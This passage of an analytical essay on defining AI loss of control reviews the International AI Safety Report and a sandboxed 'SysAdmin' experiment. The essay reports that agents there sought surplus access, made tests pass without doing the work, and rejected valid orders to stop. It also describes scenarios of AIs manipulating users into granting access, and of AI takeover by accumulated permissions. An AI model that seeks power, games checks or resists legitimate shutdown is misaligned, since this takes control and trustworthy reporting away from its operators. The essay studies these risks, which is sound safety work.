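The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), limits its definition to severe cases, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This includes cases where people could recover with great difficulty. The 2025 edition had required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it uncertain whether such cases counted.

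Bengio and colleagues also separate active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, where people come to rely on AI too heavily. The report treats active loss as a malfunction. It discusses scenarios similar to passive loss in a separate chapter on risks to human autonomy.

Permission explains much of this split. An AI that disables a monitor has usually acted without authorisation, but passive loss can happen without any breach. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for several months to help detect tumours were about 6% worse at detecting them without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. The hospitals and the participants had agreed to use the AI, and people could become more dependent on it without it exceeding its instructions.

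The two distinctions don't match exactly. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think AIs should be free of it. The loss of control would then be active, even though that person had authorised what the AI did. An AI can also contribute to passive loss by its own behaviour. Oberman's adviser, for example, builds reliance by choosing engaging messages, while only doing its job of giving advice.

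Research on whether loss of control is likely has focused on the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and concludes that they make loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The review leaves out passive loss and cases where people delegate decisions to AI, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a society that has authorised everything its AIs do.

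### Needed and surplus access

One way to limit active loss is the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. A payroll program, for example, needs to read salaries but not medical records.

Stix and colleagues recommend applying the rule to AI systems. They distinguish an AI's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, what its developers authorise it to do with them. An AI might be connected to a social media site but not permitted to post there. They argue that limiting both is practical because researchers don't first have to agree on which abilities make an AI dangerous. But the limits make the AI less useful, so companies will have reasons to relax them.

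System administrators are a good test of the rule because they have a lot of power over other people's computers and could easily take more than they need. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave AI agents this job inside an isolated computer system. They define an agent as seeking power if it goes "beyond what is necessary" for its tasks in trying to gain resources, escape supervision or avoid shutdown.

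Each task in the experiment has a baseline of the minimum resources and permissions it requires. An agent may obtain more powerful access if the task calls for it, and only access beyond the minimum counts as power-seeking. In one task, the agent has to create an account that allows an auditor to read certain records. If the agent also gives itself unrestricted rights, those rights are surplus.

#### How the experiment worked

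In each run, an agent worked through ten tasks in a single session, with up to 25 steps per task. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks where extra power would be useful but not essential, and they did not tell the agents to seek it. They varied the pressure on each agent by showing it a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts, both messages, or neither. Seven models each did ten runs under each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

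Another copy of one of the tested models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judge. It looked for five kinds of power-seeking:

- self-preservation
- increasing autonomy
- acquiring resources
- modifying the environment
- strategic concealment

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers checked all 51 and agreed with the judge on 40. They also checked a sample of the other tasks and found nothing the judge had missed.

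Azarm and colleagues then corrected the estimates for the judge's mistakes:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that it did not flag, and q₁ is the share of tasks with real power-seeking that it flagged. The estimates were 0.996 for q₀ and 1 for q₁, which reduce the overall rate from 1.8% to 1.4%. Setting q₁ to 1 assumes that none of the 2,749 unflagged tasks contained power-seeking, although the reviewers had read only some of them.

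The table shows the corrected rate for each model. The last column is a separate score, from 0 to 1, for resisting an order to change course.

| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | Resistance to changing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
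| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking overall. Before correction, the rate was 1.0% with the threat alone, 2.0% with no pressure, and 2.1% in each of the other two conditions. Task difficulty seems to have mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

To check that the method could detect power-seeking at all, Azarm and colleagues also ran 40 sessions in which they explicitly told an agent to seek extra power. The judge flagged all 40. This shows that it can recognise blatant cases, but is weaker evidence that it can recognise subtle ones.

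#### What counts as surplus

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 24 of the 51 flagged tasks. Azarm and colleagues think that many of these flags reflect confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. A strict permission test would count this as a breach because the agent went beyond its assignment, but it is much less clear that the agent was seeking power.

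When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below the 70% threshold, it sometimes went back to tasks it had failed and tried to fix them, openly stating that it wanted to avoid termination. The judge treated this as self-preservation. But the operators had assigned those tasks and told the agent that its pass rate mattered, so it could reasonably have regarded the repairs as part of its job.

The baseline also depends on custom. At first the judge flagged too many actions, so Azarm and colleagues revised its instructions to ignore unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. That makes sense for finding unusual behaviour, but it means "surplus" partly measures how far an agent departs from what human administrators usually do. If people routinely gave and used more access than they needed, an AI could do the same without affecting its score.

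Agents also broke rules without gaining any power. Some made the automated tests pass without doing the work the tests were meant to check. Azarm and colleagues call this specification gaming and found it more pronounced than power-seeking, especially in the two GPT models. It goes against what the operators wanted, but it gives an agent no more control over the system than honest work would.

#### Refusing a valid order to stop

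The most striking results are not counted in the power-seeking score. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert that ordered it to abandon its task and included the correct verification code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Grok 4 also refused some.

Under the EU Code's definition, this matters more than the 1.4%, because operators who cannot stop an agent have lost some of their ability to direct it. But in their written reasoning, Claude described the alerts as an impostor's attempts to trick it, GPT-5.2 asked for better proof of authority, and Grok treated the alerts as attempts to get around its safety rules. The researchers had no way to send Claude an official system message mid-conversation, so the alert reached it through the channel for ordinary users.

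An agent that obeyed anyone who claimed to be in charge would be easy to hijack, so some suspicion is useful. Here it was mistaken, because the order was valid. The agents were refusing to be controlled, but they said it was because the person giving the order lacked permission. A permission test needs both a list of what the agent may do and a reliable way for the agent to recognise who holds authority.

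The experiment provides only modest evidence about how AI systems behave elsewhere. All the runs used the same tasks in the same order, so the 2,800 results cover only ten distinct tasks. The sessions were short compared with a deployment that lasts for weeks, and stronger models have since replaced those tested. Such limits are common. None of the 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* received a high rating for how well its findings would carry over to real use.

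### When people authorise everything

Azarm and colleagues measure access beyond what a task needs, which is slightly different from access beyond what anyone has permitted. Suppose a landlord gives a plumber a master key and says to use it freely. If the plumber looks around every flat while fixing one tap, the landlord has permitted it, but the repair doesn't require it. A plumber without a key who breaks down a door to stop a flood does what the repair requires, but without permission. The Senate bill is mainly about permission, while least privilege is about need.

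Both tests depend on how broad the assignment is. In SysAdmin, an agent's surplus is the access it takes minus the access it needs for its task. If the task is to reset one password, almost any further access is surplus. If the task is to keep a company's computers running, the agent may legitimately need access to nearly all of them. If the task is to govern a country for the benefit of its people, hardly anything is surplus, because an AI could use almost any power for that purpose.

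If an AI's assignment has no limits, the permission test becomes as trivial as the claim that an AI controls whatever it can control, because the AI cannot exceed its permission. A voluntary handover of everything would therefore never count as a takeover, even if people had given up any means of reversing it. If the rules are instead so detailed that software breaks one every day, each of those violations would count as a takeover.

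People can also give an AI an unlimited assignment in small steps. Imagine a city that lets an AI time its traffic lights. The AI then needs access to bus schedules, and later to police and ambulance dispatch so that it can clear the roads in an emergency. Each permission might be the minimum needed for a task the council wants done. After twenty years the AI could be running the city, and an inspector applying the principle of least privilege would have approved every request, because each task needed the access. Nobody would have checked whether the council could still run the city itself.

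Stix and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale. They think economic and strategic pressures will probably bring society eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and ability to cause loss of control if something went wrong. The cause might be unintended goals or an ordinary malfunction. An AI could reach this position without breaking any rule. It would resemble Pettit's doorkeeper, who leaves every door open but could shut any of them.

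Permissions may not be genuine either. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. An administrator who clicks "allow" after reading a false explanation has not meaningfully consented, even though the computer records a permission. To exclude such cases, the test would have to examine how the AI obtained its permissions, which would be much harder than checking the access log.

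A definition based on permission must also specify whose permission counts. SB 53 covers a model evading the control of its "developer or user", so a user's instruction to escape the developer does not make the escape acceptable. But the law has no test for cases where the developer and the user agree and everyone else objects. A junta could build its own AI, order it to seize the government and give it every permission it needed, and the AI would obey its developer and user throughout. Permissions alone cannot determine whether this is an AI takeover or a human coup, because that depends on who holds power afterwards.

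The opposite problem arises if AIs have no assigned task. The phrase "beyond the scope intended" suits a tool, which its designers build for some purpose. The AIs in Barnett's scenario are legal persons, and a legal person may do anything the law doesn't forbid. If they bought most of the world's land, they would exceed no assignment, and the sellers would have permitted every sale.
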